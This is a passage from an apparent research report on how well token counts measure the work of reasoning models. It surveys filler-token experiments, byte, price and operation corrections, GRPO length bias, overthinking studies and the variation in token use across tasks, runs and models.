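Even meaningless tokens can help a model. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each column of digits is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. With twelve three-digit numbers in the list, the model was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is close to guessing. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it was right every time.

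The dots work because a model computes a hidden state at every position in the text, and later positions can use what it computed at earlier ones. Each dot is a place to work out one of the sums. The model can use a row of dots only for calculations that don't depend on one another's results. Written reasoning doesn't have this limit, so in theory it can solve problems that filler can't help with, such as whether two points in a large network are connected. The model was also hard to train to use filler. Training on dots alone left it at about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than without them, and Pfau and colleagues got the perfect score only by mixing in worked solutions made up of independent sums.

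At that time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that some newer models benefit from it without any special training. He gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. When he added the numbers 1 to 300 to the prompt, it got 51%, and 300 words of dummy Latin worked just as well. The effect varied widely between models. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, filler raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 43% to 57%, made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's, and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53% to 32%.

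The gain from filler tokens also varies between tasks. DeepSeek V3 gained almost nothing from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic. Brauer and colleagues gave the same model small systems of equations, in which it had to find one unknown to calculate the next, and filler nearly doubled its accuracy, from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%. When they asked the models to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%.

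Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models were calculating at the filler positions, since filler might have helped just by changing the style of the prompt. They took pairs of problems that differed in one fact, copied the model's internal record of the 100 filler dots from the first problem into the second, and left everything else alone. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the first problem. In the other cases, that answer usually ranked much higher than before among the model's candidate answers. They also read intermediate results from the hidden states at the filler positions with 82 to 94% accuracy.

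In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the filler, so a provider would bill it as input and a count of output tokens would exclude it. But a model can also write its own filler. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, often did so when Brauer and colleagues asked it to. On those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%. The output total would include those tokens but would not distinguish them from 25 tokens of a written solution or 25 tokens of padding.

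### Correcting by bytes, price or operations

A forecaster could accept everything above and still compare token counts from different models by first converting them into a more uniform unit, if there is a reliable way to do so.

Counting bytes is the obvious way to avoid differences between tokenizers. A byte is the storage needed for one English letter, and Willison's passage contains the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer is used. OpenRouter's four-character units work in nearly the same way and let Summerville separate the tokenizer change from changes in what people were asking. Byte counts still vary between languages, because the usual encoding uses one byte for most English characters, two for Arabic letters and three for Chinese characters. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text takes 0.87 times as many bytes in Cantonese as in English and 3.94 times as many in Shan.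 This variation is much smaller than the factor of 15 for tokens, but still too large to ignore.

Bytes also measure only the length of the text. In OpenRouter's units, the typical reply to a short prompt was 62% shorter with Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6, while the typical reply to a prompt of more than 10,000 tokens was 13 to 30% longer. A byte count would treat the shorter replies as less work, although some of them were presumably just as useful. Outsiders cannot make the correction where a provider hides the reasoning text.

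Counting dollars instead of tokens has the advantage of giving each kind of token its own weight, and a buyer who pays more for a better model presumably expects more from it. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 and $20 for Opus 5.5, so a count in dollars gives each output token from Fable, the stronger model, twice the weight.

But prices change for reasons unrelated to what the tokens achieve. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut on 30 July 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of that model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came three weeks after the launch and that OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. A customer who sent Luna the same requests before and after the cut got the same work, but a count in dollars fell by 80%. Anthropic's fast mode doubles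 the price of Fable 5.2 to $80 per million output tokens for the same output, delivered faster. OpenAI generally charges the same rate per token at every reasoning level of a given model, so the dollar count rises with reasoning tokens whether or not the extra reasoning helps.

Prices do not fully correct for differences between tokenizers. Anthropic left the price per token unchanged when it introduced its new tokenizer, so the same text became more expensive. Summerville found that the cost of a given amount of text rose by 12 to 27% for prompts of more than 2,000 tokens. Costs rose less than token counts, mainly because many of the extra tokens were cached input.

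Counting operations is the most thorough of the three corrections. It accounts for model size and context length, and it includes continuous thoughts, repeated loops and rejected drafts, which take computation whether or not they leave text behind. It also reflects most tokenizer differences, since a model that splits a text into 60% more tokens does more computation to process it. But the calculation requires the number of active parameters, which companies seldom publish for their best models. Without it, an outsider has to guess from prices and speeds.

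Models also differ in how much they achieve with each operation. In the table above, GPT-3 uses more than five times as many operations per token as Kimi K2, so this correction would count a GPT-3 token as more than five times as much work, although Kimi K2 is far more capable. Better training and design let newer models do more with each operation, and counting operations would treat that improvement as a reduction in work.

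The correction also fails within a single model. When Greenblatt lengthened the filler count from 1,000 to 3,000, which about tripled the number of filler tokens, Opus 4.5's accuracy went from 51.5% to 50.2%. The same model solved 90.6% of the problems when given 12,000 tokens for ordinary written reasoning.

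## What additional reasoning tokens contribute to an answer

Experiments on single models show that tokens from the same model differ in how much they contribute to an answer, which text-rate conversion also fails to account for. On hard problems, a model may need long reasoning to answer correctly. On easier problems, more than half of the reasoning often comes after the model has settled on its answer. On a few kinds of question, longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

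### Problems that need many steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on every position in the text at once, using the results of the layer below. A transformer that has to answer immediately can therefore do only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the question is.

Suppose a question describes five cups in a row, lists 1,000 swaps of two cups each, and asks for the final order. Each swap acts on the order the previous one produced. A transformer can combine some neighbouring swaps in parallel, but a long enough list will exceed what its layers can handle. If it writes down the order after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time, because it can read the previous result from the text. At five tokens a swap, that takes 5,000 tokens, and nearly all of them contribute to the answer.

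*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer can gain from reasoning tokens depends on how the number of tokens grows with *n*, the length of the question.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
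| About log *n* | At most, problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The cups problem is impossible to solve without reasoning tokens only if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which log *n* tokens would help, so in theory a small number of reasoning tokens may add almost nothing, even though a large number adds a great deal.

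Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. They designed a transformer that carries out one step of the machine with each token it generates. Each token records the machine's latest move, and the transformer uses the earlier tokens to find what the machine last wrote at the current spot on the tape. Simulating *t* steps of the machine therefore takes *t* tokens.

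This is the strongest support for the idea that every token does a fixed amount of work, since each one performs exactly one step. But the theorem describes what a transformer with ideal parameters could do, and training may not produce such a model. A Turing machine can also run a wasteful program, so that each token still performs one step but most steps are unnecessary.

### How accuracy changes with length

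The practical gains from reasoning can be very large, as when it doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score in Greenblatt's tests. Each further token tends to add less, however. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites evidence that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts when a model tries a problem repeatedly, although no universal law covers every way of using extra computation. Longer reasoning within one attempt often gives a similar curve, at least for a while:

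accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens and *b* is the gain from each doubling. If *b* is five percentage points, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds five points, and so does going from 16,000 to 32,000. Each token in the second stretch contributes a sixteenth as much as a token in the first.

Additional reasoning tokens cannot keep raising accuracy forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In *s1* (2025), accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, reached 57% at 7,320 reasoning tokens. The methods tested eventually levelled off or reached limits on text length. Easy questions leave almost no room for improvement. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 answered 97.4% of simple questions correctly with no reasoning tokens, so reasoning could add at most 2.6 points.

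Some published accuracy curves even fall as reasoning gets longer, but this can result from how researchers compute them. They often average only the attempts still running at a given length. Suppose four attempts are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the attempts still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) separated this effect from real changes in the answers. They used small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Every 512 tokens, they copied the attempt, ended the copy's reasoning and had the model give an answer. The table shows the results between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on the harder problems in MATH-500, a set of school competition problems.

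| Model | Accuracy among running attempts | Change from better answers | Change from attempts finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | −8.3 points | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | −4.4 points | +20.0 | −24.4 |

The answers were improving even though the curve was falling. When the researchers raised the smaller model's limit to 16,384 tokens, the estimated gain from 4,096 tokens to the new limit was 7.9 points, but the margin of error included zero. This result is consistent with later tokens adding less but doesn't establish it.

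### Why responses get longer during training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic, a program scored the answers, and training made the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while the responses grew steadily longer. They describe the extra length as "thinking time" and say it helped the model develop habits such as reconsidering its steps and trying other approaches.

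The length also depended on how DeepSeek set up the training. Its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two later projects whose responses levelled off, one at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000 and the other at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000. The projects probably differed in other ways too, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

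Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in the mathematics of the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO has the model write a group of *G* answers to each question and compares each answer with the rest of the group. Without a rule that limits the size of each update, the quantity it maximises is

(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ *r*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ

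with

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

|*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and *R*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ratio *r*ᵢₜ is the probability of token *t* under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely when *A*ᵢ is positive and makes them less likely when it is negative. Dividing by |*o*ᵢ| spreads this effect evenly over the answer's tokens, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller share.

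If the model writes four answers and two are right, the mean and standard deviation of *R* are both 0.5, so *A* is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

| Answer | Tokens | *A* | Push on each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, short | 500 | +1 | +0.0020 |
| Right, long | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | −1 | −0.0020 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

Training favours the short answer when both are right, but when both are wrong, it penalises each token of the long answer only a quarter as much as each token of the short one. The model can therefore reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer.

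To test this, Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and standard deviation, then trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family with both the original and corrected versions of GRPO. Responses got longer as scores rose under both versions, but with ordinary GRPO they kept getting longer after scores began to improve more slowly. The corrected version stopped that growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. So some of the extra length came with better reasoning, and some was a by-product of the formula. Liu and colleagues also checked five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, and found that all five divided by length, although PPO's own formula does not.

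It is less clear how much this matters for large models. The values of *A* in a group always add to zero, so the push towards short right answers can offset the push towards long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the effect on GRPO is small for this reason, but that it is stronger in a related method called GSPO. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training problems favour longer answers overall because the model gets more of those problems wrong. DeepSeek's preprint gives R1-Zero's objective without the division by length, so the bias may explain little of the growth in that model.

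Rewarding length directly is a simpler way to test whether longer responses are better in themselves. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports trying this with small models that answer questions about images. The responses became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed.

### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3 in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution took 39 tokens and gave the right answer. In the others, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, the full response counts as nine minutes of human thought and the first solution as 23 seconds.

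The researchers then used problems ranging from primary-school level (the ASDIV set) to school competitions. When a reasoning model's response contained the right answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time. That first solution generally made up less than 60% of the response's tokens. The table compares two reasoning models with an ordinary one.

| Model | ASDIV accuracy | ASDIV tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
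| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (ordinary) | 96.3% | 213 | 86.8% | 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 742 | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 845 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

On the easy problems, QwQ generated 3.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary model and scored 0.6 points higher. On the harder problems, it generated four times as many and scored 6.2 points higher. QwQ and the ordinary model are different models, so reasoning length is only one possible reason for the differences in score.

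Later studies measure when the answer settles within each response. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) took responses from Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, and made the model state an answer after every 2,048 reasoning tokens. Lorup counted the answer as settled once every later answer matched the final one. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and on a broader set 64% did. Half of the responses had settled within the first 36% of their reasoning.

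*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) gives a similar range, 41 to 52%, for five models on five benchmarks. Its definition is looser because it counts from the first time the model's answer matches the final one, even if the answer changes in between. The difference matters in an example from *Settle* (2026), where a model first reaches the right answer after 1,235 tokens and later changes it. Under any definition, a settled answer can be wrong, in which case the remaining tokens do not correct it.

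In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer before its reasoning was complete. They compared the probe with a second language model that read only the text and judged whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%.

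On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved along with the text. Boppana and colleagues measured how far the probe and the text diverged as the reasoning went on, with zero meaning that they advanced together. For DeepSeek-R1, the divergence was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, showed a smaller difference between the two benchmarks, at 0.435 and 0.227. The same model's tokens can therefore be mostly redundant on one kind of question and mostly necessary on another, and a token total does not distinguish the two.

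### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Additional reasoning tokens can make answers less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built questions to find cases where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which they call inverse scaling. One set of questions mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% with long reasoning. When the distraction was code snippets instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

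The reasoning text suggests how this happens. The models tried to use every piece of information in the question, and returned to the distractions even after considering the simple answer. Some questions began like the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution.

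Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one design, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the other, they had it answer each question five times and ranked the responses by length. Ranking produced the larger drop, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 on the fruit questions with five distractions, but it is weaker evidence that length causes errors. A model tends to write more when it is stuck, so the length may be a symptom of the difficulty. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), for example, found that reasoning models switched approach more often in wrong answers to hard mathematics problems, and used more tokens as a result. R1's large drop did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, whereas Opus 4's decline appeared in both designs.

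Inverse scaling is also far from universal. OpenAI's o3 did better on the questions with code when Gema and colleagues asked it to reason more, and models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. The researchers had to construct questions that triggered the problem, so it is probably uncommon in everyday use. When it occurs, text-rate conversion counts the extra tokens as extra work even though they made the model's answers worse.

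### What happens when reasoning is cut

The most direct way to test how much reasoning tokens contribute to an answer is to remove some and measure accuracy again. Researchers have done this by training models to write less and by stopping them early. In the table, "tokens kept" is the token count of the shortened version relative to the original.

| Method | Model and problems | Tokens kept | Accuracy |
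| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on shorter solutions (Chen and colleagues) | QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 | 51% | About the same |
| Training on shorter solutions (Lorup) | Qwen3.5-9B, 8,983 varied problems | 66% | 82.2% before, 82.0% after |
| Stopping when the probe is confident (Boppana and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 32% | 97% of the original score |
| Stopping when the probe is confident (Boppana and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% of the original score |
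| Stopping when successive answers agree (Zhou and colleagues) | 1.5-billion-parameter model, MATH-500 | 58% | 77.3% before, 65.5% after |

Lorup's experiment is the largest and most careful of these. He had Qwen3.5-9B attempt about 3,000 problems four times each, then trained it on the two shortest correct attempts at each problem, plus a small share of answers the model had worked out by comparing its own attempts. After a second round with new problems, the resulting model, Concise-9B, wrote a third fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Under text-rate conversion, that would count as losing a third of the workforce. Of the reasoning tokens saved, 86% came from the part after the answer had settled.

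Shortening the reasoning did some harm on the problems that needed the most of it. The main comparison's limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens cut off the original model on 213 of the 1,276 hard problems and Concise-9B on 93. When Lorup let those attempts continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer hard problems than the original. The size of the loss is uncertain (the margin of error runs from 1 to 49), but 15 of the 25 were among the 279 competition mathematics problems, where long reasoning still helped and the training had removed some of it.

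The saving also depends on how wordy the model was to begin with. The same recipe cut token use by only about 3% in Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from another developer. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the same share of every model's reasoning is redundant.

Stopping a model early works less well without special training, because it is hard to tell during an attempt whether the answer will change again. If Lorup had known in advance where each answer would settle and stopped the response there, Qwen3.5-9B would have given the same answers with 35 to 44% of the tokens. A rule that doesn't require this knowledge, stopping once three answers in a row agree, lowered accuracy by as much as 9.2 points.

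### Redundancy or checking

The tokens after a settled answer might still be useful as a check. Adding up a column of figures a second time is not wasted effort if the total stays the same, because it could have revealed a mistake. Measuring when an answer settles can't show how useful such checks are, because a check that finds a mistake changes the answer, and its tokens are then counted as reasoning from before the answer settled. Only checks that leave the answer unchanged are counted as coming afterward, so those tokens look redundant.

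Experiments that intervene in the reasoning are more informative. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning at 90 points where it had the right answer. The inserted text stated that the model had made an error, then presented a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model had to answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it recovered almost completely and was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the false correction.

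This shows that continued reasoning can work as a check, at least in a small model that can still reread the original solution. It doesn't show how often models make mistakes of their own that need repairing. The earlier comparison of attempts still running is better evidence for that, because it had no planted mistakes and answers improved by 8.5 and 20.0 points on problems the models had not yet finished.

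Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model that already has the right answer might lose it by continuing to reason. They found 379 points at which the small model had just reached a right answer, and continued the reasoning four times from each. In 348 cases all four continuations kept the answer, and on average continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Because every starting answer was right, the test could only detect harm. But it suggests that unnecessary checking seldom ruins an answer, and that its main drawback is the extra tokens it uses.

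Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation on MMLU questions. Such steps were less than half as common in responses where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. In a question about Python, R1 first leaned towards an answer that was correct for an older version of the language, then identified the difference and changed its answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Reconsidering therefore seems to reflect real uncertainty in many cases, although the researchers found no consistent link between the exact timing of such steps and changes in the probe's prediction.

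Training models to write less is a broader test of the objection. If most of the tokens Lorup removed had helped catch mistakes, Concise-9B should have made noticeably more mistakes. It did not on most problems, so many of those tokens were evidently redundant. Its worse performance on competition mathematics suggests that some of them were useful there.

Even useful checks do less work per token than the reasoning before them. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, then spends another 2,000 tokens on a check that raises this to 92%. The first stretch uses about 2,200 tokens for each right answer, while the check uses 100,000 for each additional right answer, 45 times as many. The check may still be well worthwhile if a wrong answer would have serious consequences, but text-rate conversion counts each stretch as 20 minutes of human thought.

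## How token use varies between tasks, runs, models and years

The number of tokens a model needs for a given result varies, partly because some reasoning is redundant. It also depends on the task, chance, the model and its settings, and the year. Some studies of this variation compared only tasks that every model got right, while others averaged over right and wrong answers, which makes it harder to tell wasteful models from weak ones.

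### Token counts and human response times

The most direct evidence that tokens track human effort comes from a psychology study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. They timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models because, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*, a model's processing time depends mainly on its hardware. The longer a problem took people, the more tokens the models tended to generate. Arithmetic was the least demanding kind for both, and ARC the most.

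*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares DeepSeek-R1's token counts with human times on seven kinds of problem. Within a single kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in human time account for about a third of the variation in tokens. The correlation between the averages for the seven kinds was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points, and averaging hides the scatter among individual problems.

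Part of the match between human response times and token counts may come from the time people spend reading. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on finding the best explanation for a set of facts. Problem length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response times. The link between those times and the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used remained strong after the researchers controlled for length. They included both right and wrong answers, but counting only the right ones made no significant difference.

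Even a perfect correlation would not give an exchange rate between tokens and human time. Hu and Wang calculate

*r* = Corr(log *C*, log *RT*)

where *C* is the number of reasoning tokens and *RT* the human response time. If a model used ten times as many tokens on every problem, each log *C* would rise by the same amount and *r* would not change. Nor would it change if tokens grew with the square of human time. The table shows three imaginary models.

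| Human time | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 20 seconds | 400 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 400 tokens |
| 40 seconds | 800 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 1,600 tokens |

All three models have a correlation of exactly 1, but they differ in the rate required for text-rate conversion. A minute of human time corresponds to 1,200 tokens for model A, 12,000 for model B, and anywhere from 600 to 2,400 for model C, depending on the problem. The formula also has no term for accuracy, so a long wrong answer can fit the pattern as well as a long right one.

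Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the correlation reflects effort at all. When they varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of the tasks, including not at all, its accuracy hardly changed on five. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as one-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern whether or not the length helps.

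Hu and Wang disagree in part. They compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, for example with and without carrying, on GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version. The harder problems took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is difficult to explain as a general habit of writing at length. In their main experiment, the correlation between tasks stayed at about 0.89 at low, medium and high effort. This is weaker evidence, because the effort settings barely changed the number of tokens.

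Hu and Wang also cite earlier work on smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote long reasoning, but the average correlation between its length and human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. So the strength of the relationship depends on how developers trained the model.

### Larger tasks and combined tasks

The differences between tasks are much larger when agents do the work. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition for agents that help to run industrial equipment. Across all runs, including failed ones, the agents used an average of 20,000 tokens per run on the lightest of eleven scenarios, a question about forecasting models, and 373,000 on the heaviest, a decision about maintenance work. The competition gave both scenarios the same weight in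 the score. Systems with several agents took longer to finish but used fewer tokens, so token counts were not a reliable guide to how long a system ran.

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that agents can use far more tokens on the same task when the programming language is rare in their training data. They used some of the extra tokens struggling with the language's syntax rather than improving the solution. In other cases, the agent first wrote the program in Python and then translated it. Agents also kept revising solutions that had already passed every test, even though they could see all the tests.

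A good unit of work should also be additive, so that two jobs done together count as much as the same two done separately. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of this on ten reasoning models. The researchers joined 250 pairs of MATH-500 problems into single questions and compared the amount of reasoning on each with the total for its two problems solved separately. Most of the models reasoned longer on harder problems, but none passed the joined-problem test. Two questions sent in one request may therefore use a different number of tokens than the same questions sent separately.

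### Repeated runs of the same task

The software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs at the same task can proceed differently. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the token use of programming agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, attempted every task four times with the same agent software. The token counts include both input and output from all attempts, including failed ones.

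When a model attempted the same task four times, the highest token count was about twice the lowest on average, and 30 times the lowest in extreme cases. Because this compares the extremes of four runs, two runs picked at random would typically differ by less than twofold. Accuracy rose modestly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. In high-token runs, agents were much more likely to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

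Random differences between runs average out in a forecast that covers trillions of tokens, but the extra tokens that models tend to use when they fail do not. The models all solved the same 230 tasks and all failed another 100, and they generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve, so they keep searching and retrying. Under text-rate conversion, an agent that struggles with a job and fails would count as more workers than one that finishes it quickly.

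SWE-bench Verified also includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each fix. Bai and colleagues compared those estimates with the tokens the agents used and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. Of the tasks the experts put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average over-an-hour task, while 11.1% of the over-an-hour tasks took fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute task. The experts estimated times in a few broad bands rather than timing the work, so some of the mismatch could be their error. Still, a forecaster who wants to convert tokens into developers' time can learn only a little from token counts about which tasks would take developers longest.

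The agents could not predict their own token use much better. Bai and colleagues asked each one to inspect the code before starting the task and estimate how many tokens it would need. The highest correlation with actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself.

The total also depends on the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and managing its history. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of each accepted feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, even though the model, the feature to build and the review standard were the same. Accuracy was roughly equal because every accepted feature had passed the same review.

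The wording of a request can also affect how much reasoning a task needs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper* (2026) gave an agent five programming tasks, each worded in eleven ways. One task was to fix a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Given the original bug report, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% at high effort. With the ten other wordings, which were more structured, it succeeded 99.6% of the time overall. Some of the reasoning at high effort therefore probably replaced work that a person could have done by describing the problem better. On the other four tasks, the agent's success rate was either near 100% or varied less with the wording, so it is unclear how large this effect is in general.

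### Different models on the same questions

Comparing models' token use fairly requires questions that all of them answer correctly. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which compared models available in mid-2025, included five questions as easy as naming the capital of Australia, and every model got them right. On these questions, most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used about four times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest. Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many.

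The gap was smaller on six mathematics problems that nearly all the models solved, with Magistral using about three times as many tokens as the reference models. It was smaller still on logic puzzles, but success rates there varied widely, so that comparison shows less about efficiency. There were also very few questions, and they had to be easy enough for every model to finish within 30,000 tokens.

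One of the mathematics problems asks for the largest number of apples on any of six trees. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens on it, and GPT-OSS-120B used 268. Both reached the right answer, 220. At Aschenbrenner's rate, R1's count converts to 31 minutes of human thinking and GPT-OSS's to less than three. GPT-OSS wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result far fewer times.

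Bai and colleagues provide a larger comparison at equal accuracy, using 230 tasks that every model solved. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 across all 500 tasks, and a gap remained on these 230. The models also ranked in much the same order by token use on the 100 tasks that none of them solved. This suggests that heavy token use depends mostly on the model rather than the task.

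In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared models on 200 mathematics problems. They dropped problems that almost every model or almost no model solved, then chose from the rest those on which token use varied most. The gaps in token use are therefore wider than they would be on an ordinary test. The averages include wrong answers, and each model's token count comes from its own tokenizer. The table shows pairs of models from their results.

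| Model | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 5,003 | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 25,492 | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20,154 | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36,212 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 19,541 | 66.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 19,424 | 25.0% |

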